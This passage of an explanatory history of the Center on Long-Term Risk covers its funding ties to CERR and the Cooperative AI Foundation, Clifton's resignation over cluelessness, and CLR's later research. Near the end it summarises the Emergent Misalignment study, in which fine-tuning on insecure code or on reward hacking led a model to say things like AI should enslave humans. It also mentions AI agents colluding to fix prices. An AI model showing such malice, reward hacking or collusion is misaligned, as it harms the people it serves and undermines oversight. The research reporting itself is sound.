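The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit that took advice on grants from CLR staff, had far more to spend. In 2021, partly on their recommendation, it committed $15 million to create the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on making advanced AI systems better at cooperating. It gave another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author on safe Pareto improvements. Together, the two grants were about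 sixteen times what the CLR Fund gave to everyone in the table. CERR also invested in Anthropic, then a new AI company.

Conitzer's laboratory, which works on game theory suited to advanced AI agents, resembled an institute CLR had already been considering. At the end of 2020, CLR was in contact with several universities about founding an academic institute, possibly on decision theory and AI, because a university would have more prestige than an independent charity. Oesterheld became the laboratory's assistant director.

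CLR had mixed feelings about its advice to CERR. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had not compared causes systematically and had mostly looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network.

That network was small, and the same people appear in it on several sides:

- CERR gave CLR about $1.24 million in 2021, while CLR staff were advising it. CLR warned that without this support it might struggle to keep operating at the same level.
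- Ruairi Donnelly chaired CLR's board and was a prospective trustee of CAIF. So was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.
- Vollmer, a former head of CLR, sat on its board in 2021 and 2022. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures, the name that CERR now uses after a period as Polaris Ventures.
- Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of both CLR and CAIF, and Macroscopic has funded both.

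CLR had some safeguards against conflicts of interest. It disclosed that CERR was funding it, ran the CLR Fund independently of CERR, and barred the fund from making grants to CLR or its affiliated projects. The fund did support at least four former CLR staff, including Oesterheld. For two of these grants, Treutlein's and the one for an AI governance degree, two of the three fund managers had worked with the applicant, and they wrote that they had carefully considered the conflict of interest. CAIF has policies on conflicts of interest among its trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* page. But CLR's reviews of 2020 and 2021 describe no rule for staff who advised an organisation that was also helping to pay their salaries.

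CERR's decision to support cooperative AI is weak evidence that outsiders found CLR's case convincing, because some of the advice behind it came from CLR. This doesn't imply that the grants were bad. Boards will overlap in a new subject with few specialists, and Conitzer was an established computer scientist whom other funders might well have backed.

### How the Cooperative AI Foundation began

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had founded a research centre on AI governance and later joined DeepMind, did more than anyone at CLR did to establish cooperative AI as a field. He led *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2020 and a May 2021 commentary in *Nature* that announced the foundation. Clifton did not co-write either work. The DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel co-wrote both, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* credits him with a part in two papers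 that launched the field. Researchers had held a first workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS in 2020, before the foundation existed.

The two efforts overlapped, however. Clifton's agenda came out a year before *Open Problems*, and Dafoe was one of Stastny's five co-authors on the paper about agents with different norms. When CERR committed the money, three CLR staff formed a team to set up the foundation. CLR did not name them, but Clifton was probably one, since he was a CAIF research analyst by March 2022. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student and CLR fellow, joined the team later and became the foundation's research director.

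The first list of prospective trustees, on an early Cooperative AI Foundation web page, included Dafoe, Amodei, Donnelly, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, but not Clifton. By May 2026 the foundation listed Clifton as a trustee, alongside Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Graepel and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Amodei and Donnelly were no longer on the list.

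### Cooperation without coercion

Clifton's clearest contribution to the foundation's thinking was a seminar he gave with Martin, the CLR Fund grantee, on 10 March 2022. In their abstract for the foundation, they pointed out that many of the skills agents need to cooperate also help them do harm. An agent that understands others well can find deals they will accept, but it can also deceive and manipulate them. The same is true of the ability to make commitments, as Clifton had already noted in his agenda.

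Clifton and Martin argued that the foundation should therefore concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously useful for other purposes, an approach they called "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". This requires a funder to tell the two kinds of skill apart, so they also presented early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence.

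Measurement is the hard part, because a skill's effects depend on where it is tested. The ability to make commitments will look entirely beneficial in a game where agents can only make promises, but it may make everyone worse off if they can also make threats. A useful test therefore has to include opportunities for coercion and resemble the situations real systems will face, which nobody knows in advance.

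CAIF adopted the idea, and says on its website that it wants to advance skills that raise welfare in a wide range of environments faster than skills that also serve deception or the disempowerment of others. CLR had hoped that this work would feed into the foundation's benchmarks. In 2024 CAIF gave Wellman and a colleague $347,424 to develop measures of how cooperative AI agents are, including how well they promote the welfare of others. The grant shows continued interest in the problem, but it does not show that Clifton's definition prevailed.

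### A broader mission than CLR's

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has no formal affiliation with CLR and does not focus on s-risks. It describes its mission as helping advanced AI to cooperate better, for everyone's benefit. That mission covers cooperation among people and organisations as well as machines, and ordinary failures to cooperate that would never cause astronomical suffering. Researchers can accept CAIF funding without sharing CLR's view of ethics or of the far future.

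The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory, on top of CERR's $3 million. But many of the twelve grants it had made by December 2024 have little to do with threats or war. One paid for a contest in which 117 teams built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Another gave $500,000 to Stanford researchers who study how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering someone. Harvard researchers received $233,264 to find fair ways for an AI system to act on behalf of people who want different things. A $450,000 project on negotiation and deception in language models is closer to CLR's concerns.

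The foundation took some time to start spending. It spent about £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* page on CAIF. It has since found other partners, including Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, for a fund of up to $10 million on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. Hadfield chairs the trustees. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker of Britain's AI Security Institute would become the foundation's first chief executive that October.

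The Cooperative AI Foundation still covers subjects that CLR worked on. Hammond led its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, and Clifton was one of the many co-authors. The report sorts failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they do not reach a deal. In collusion, they cooperate in ways people don't want, for example by fixing prices. The report also describes seven factors that make such failures more likely, including private information and commitment problems, the two obstacles to bargaining that Clifton had stressed in his agenda. Conflict is only one of the three kinds of failure, and CLR had hardly worked on collusion.

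In March 2026 Sauerberg also gave a seminar on safe Pareto improvements, hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation. He had been a CLR fellow in 2022, and in 2023 he received the CLR Fund's teaching grant for research on the same subject.

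## Why Clifton left, and what CLR has done since

Clifton gave up the directorship because he no longer believed that anyone could tell whether CLR's work reduced suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) published his reasons in January 2025, together with a reply from his successors. He wrote that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody can say whether they lower or raise expected total suffering. He found it plausible, but was less sure, that the same holds for efforts to improve total welfare in general.

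The other three members of CLR's conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board still supported the existing priorities. Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé had written the paper on renegotiating programs together, so some of the doubt came from people who knew the bargaining research well. Clifton had thought for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, and he wrote that changing his mind came with "no small sense of loss".

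CLR staff had worried for years about doing harm. In their *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, they wrote that their best candidate interventions were still either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", which they took as a reason to do more research before trying them. After long discussions of how attempts to shape the far future might backfire, some of them had begun to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. Three years later, Clifton had concluded that he could not expect to reduce s-risks in the way he had hoped.

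### The argument for cluelessness

The fullest version of the argument is DiGiovanni's sequence of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. It builds on "Winning isn't enough", an earlier post with Clifton as first author. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Impartial altruists who prefer one action to another need a reason to expect better consequences from it overall, counting everyone it affects, however distant. It isn't enough that the action looks good by some rule of thumb.
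2. If their picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason. Any exact figure for an action's value would be arbitrary, so they should use a range of figures. If some defensible estimates favour the first action and others favour the second, they cannot say which is better.
3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse. People can imagine some outcomes only vaguely, such as a takeover by misaligned AI, and have never thought of others. Effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good intervention into an apparently bad one, and they have probably not found them all.

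It follows that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. This is different from thinking that two actions are equally good. A small extra benefit would be enough reason to choose between two exactly equal actions, but not when one might be far better or far worse than the other.

A surrogate goal, the harmless substitute target for threats, is a bargaining intervention that could do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system will face 10 threats, its opponents will carry out one, and an executed threat causes 100 units of suffering. The developers then give the system a surrogate goal, but opponents find the new target more attractive to threaten, a danger Baumann had warned of, so they make 20 threats and carry out two. If the surrogate goal deflects 80% of executed threats, expected suffering falls from 100 to 40. If it deflects only 40%, expected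 suffering rises to 120. The developers need to know whether it will deflect more than 50%, and they have no past cases to consult.

Research might narrow that range, but the example includes only a single way of backfiring, which is already known. A full assessment would also have to cover effects that nobody has thought of, so DiGiovanni doubts that more modelling of the familiar effects would be enough.

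### Replies from CLR and elsewhere

Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over from Clifton, accepted much of this. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that people are probably unaware of many important considerations. They added that the problem is especially difficult for s-risks because they are so unlikely. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, a side effect that adds another one in a thousand doubles that chance and would be very hard to notice. They still believed CLR should continue its mission, but they did not say which step of the argument they rejected.

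DiGiovanni has collected many of the more specific answers that other people have given. William MacAskill and Nate Soares argue that since nobody knows whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad overall, the good and the bad should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that this ignorance is no evidence of an exact balance, and that each newly discovered effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones. Gregory Lewis suggests that intuitions need only be slightly better than chance to justify a choice. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence for good intuitions comes from areas such as near-term forecasting, and that it is unclear how much weight this evidence deserves on questions about superintelligence or a civilisation that has settled space.

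Richard Ngo's objection is harder to dismiss. People also act on incomplete models and overlook things in ordinary life, where they presumably aren't clueless. DiGiovanni says cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. That principle is clear, but people who disagree about how well anyone understands the far future will also disagree about when a choice is arbitrary.

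Which premise someone rejects affects what they should work on. If they think a rough best guess is always available, they should look for the interventions that do best after counting even very strange considerations. Someone who thinks it reasonable to set aside effects that nobody can assess has a case for working on near-term problems. Clifton has explored this second option since he left.

### Animal welfare and bracketing

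Clifton at first divided his time between CLR, where he mostly helped with the handover, and Polaris Ventures, the funder now called Macroscopic Ventures. At Polaris he was to lead grantmaking on animal welfare and help with grants on AI. Polaris was starting to make small animal welfare grants as "worldview diversification", which means dividing money among causes that different moral and empirical outlooks favour. It had not adopted Clifton's view of cluelessness.

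He thought animal welfare work was more likely than his previous work to fit his moral views as a whole, but he was "not confident that cluelessness doesn't undermine this, too". When a reader asked why he favoured it, he said he put some weight on ignoring considerations that nobody knows how to weigh. That leaves mainly near-term effects, and he thought animal welfare work did best on those. He added that moral views that do not depend on adding up consequences might also favour fighting the worst atrocities now under way.

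That February, Clifton set out the first reason more fully in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* (2025). He suggested that if the long-run considerations point both ways and there is no principled way to compare them, one could give them a combined weight of zero and decide based on the other considerations. He was not fully convinced by this approach, and he stressed that it does not mean believing that the long-run effects cancel out.

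In September, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turned it into a formal theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In their main example, a donor chooses between two charities. Donating to one pays for malaria nets that save a child, which is worth 10. Donating to the other grants wishes to sick children, which is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the money goes to wishes, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if it goes to nets, because saving lives may increase the population. Counting everyone, the expected value is 6 for the wishes and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. If the donor leaves out future generations, the nets are better because they are worth 10 and the wishes are worth 1.

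Bracketing may not justify animal welfare work, because there can be more than one way to choose which people or animals to leave out. Clifton has discussed a campaign to reduce meat-eating. It would spare farmed animals, but it might also lead to more wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. The campaign looks good if the wild animals are left out and bad if the farmed animals are left out, so bracketing might not settle whether to support it. In *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni (2025) argued that people could be clueless about even the near-term effects of many such interventions.

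By June 2026 Clifton was Grants Director at Macroscopic. The *Macroscopic Ventures* page on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, says Macroscopic made about $30 million in grants in 2025 and focuses on conflict, the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. So Clifton still helps to fund suffering-risk research, though he doubts its value. When he resigned, he wrote that he still wanted people who work on s-risks to succeed by their own standards.

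Macroscopic also paid for a competition to find flaws in DiGiovanni's argument. Tremlett and Aldred (2026) opened it that June in *Announcing*, and it drew 76 essays. Clifton and DiGiovanni judged them with Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher who had written an earlier paper on cluelessness.

Elliott Thornley won with an argument that even someone who accepts ranges of probabilities can rule out some actions. Suppose two sets of probabilities are defensible. Action A is worth 4 under both, B is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and C is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Tossing a coin to choose between B and C is worth 5 under both sets, so it beats A. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), Clifton admired the argument but thought it gave very weak support for B and C, since an action that is best under one set of probabilities may be terrible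 under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be such an action, if leaving to campaign for a pause is better under other defensible probabilities.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that one action can be preferable to another by degrees. In the surrogate goal example, expected suffering is 100 without the goal and between 40 and 120 with it. The midpoint of that range is 80, which is 20 less than 100, and half the range's width is 40. Vinding's formula divides 20 by 40, giving a score of 0.5 in favour of the surrogate goal. Clifton objected that the ends of such ranges are too fuzzy in practice for people to agree on a score.

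The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000, which was reserved for an entry that decisively moved the debate, and Aldred and Tremlett said they had not significantly changed their minds. Since all three had already defended some form of cluelessness, this is only weak evidence that the critics failed.

### New leaders and experiments on personas

Cook became Managing Director and Taylor became Interim Research Director. Taylor took four months to consider other options and left in August 2025. Niels Warncke, a 2024 summer fellow, then took over the empirical research. In its review of 2025, CLR wrote that departures had also significantly affected its community building. Its summer fellowship received a record number of applications, but CLR took only four fellows so it could supervise them well.

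In its *2025 Plans*, published in February, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) moved most of its research towards experiments with language models. CLR wanted a reputation in one area by the end of the year, and working relationships with AI companies and government AI safety institutes. It considered three subjects: how models acquire personas, how they behave in long interactions with one another, and how to make them useful for research on strategy. CLR chose personas, although the work on long interactions was closest to Clifton's agenda.

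A persona here is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour. CLR wants to understand and prevent malicious personas, with traits such as spite, sadism and a taste for punishment. The best-known study it took part in is *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley, Warncke and others published in February 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered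 too.

The result matters for s-risks because it shows that malice can arise as a side effect of training on something much narrower. But four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and giving a hostile answer is very different from pursuing a plan to cause suffering. CLR researchers also worked on two follow-up studies. One produced the same effect by training a model on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The other produced it with training data that contained no misaligned behaviour.

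CLR then led work on a remedy, inoculation prompting. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. The model learns to behave that way when asked, and is less likely to do so once the request is removed. Researchers at Anthropic found that the method prevented misalignment that reward hacking would otherwise have caused. In 2026 CLR published *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a caution about the evidence for the method. It also published an alternative called inoculation adapters, which it reported to work better.

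The experiments on spite are closer to Clifton's earlier work on how competition might produce it. CLR has tested whether training a model by trial and error on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, makes it spiteful in other situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded this work. CLR had not published the results when it wrote its annual review.

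The persona research is otherwise mostly new. Clifton's agenda included experiments on present-day systems, but mainly on interactions between agents. The persona experiments examine the character of a single model, and much of their relevance is to malevolence, which CLR used to rank second to conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR had recently decided to focus only on malevolent personas.

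### Proposals on bargaining, and when to act

Research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off, most clearly continues Clifton's programme. DiGiovanni leads this research, although he shares Clifton's doubts. In 2025 CLR began to draft policies that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use SPIs. It also studied when promoting SPIs might undermine them. If a campaign for SPIs leads some parties to bargain more aggressively because they expect failed talks to do less harm, the campaign could leave a party worse off even if the SPIs themselves would not.

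Outside researchers discussed the draft proposals at a workshop in February 2026. They told CLR that it needed to clarify more of the underlying concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. In April, CLR published a new SPI agenda with three parts: tests of models, conceptual work, and the use of AI to speed up the research. In its first tests, CLR examined whether models would make commitments that would unwisely rule out SPIs later, which takes up Clifton's old concern about rash early commitments. CLR has also summarised parts of its manual for the overseers of advanced AI. The summary is for colleagues who study acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other.

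CLR's most direct response to the worry about backfiring was "strategic readiness", research on when an intervention is safe to attempt. For 2026, CLR planned to identify what conditions would make it safe to put its persona and SPI work into practice, how that work might backfire, and which events would signal that it was time to act. This could prevent many foreseeable mistakes, but it cannot fully answer DiGiovanni, because researchers can only check for dangers they have thought of. Most of the work is unpublished, and by summer 2026 CLR described its research as having just two streams, personas and SPIs.

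CLR sought $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire up to three empirical researchers and one for strategic readiness. Vili Kohonen joined the empirical team in June. Daniel Tan, whom CLR had hired from the 2025 fellowship, had been on sabbatical with another alignment group since May. In November CLR listed four empirical researchers and two conceptual ones, DiGiovanni and Paul Knott. Leskelä and Macé were no longer on the staff, and Taylor had joined Clifton on the board of trustees. CLR also had four research affiliates, who work independently on subjects outside or adjacent to its main agendas.

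The Center on Long-Term Risk said a shortage of people was holding back its work on SPIs, and that August it ran a four-week online course, partly to find researchers to hire. Six of its eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas, and one worked on SPIs.
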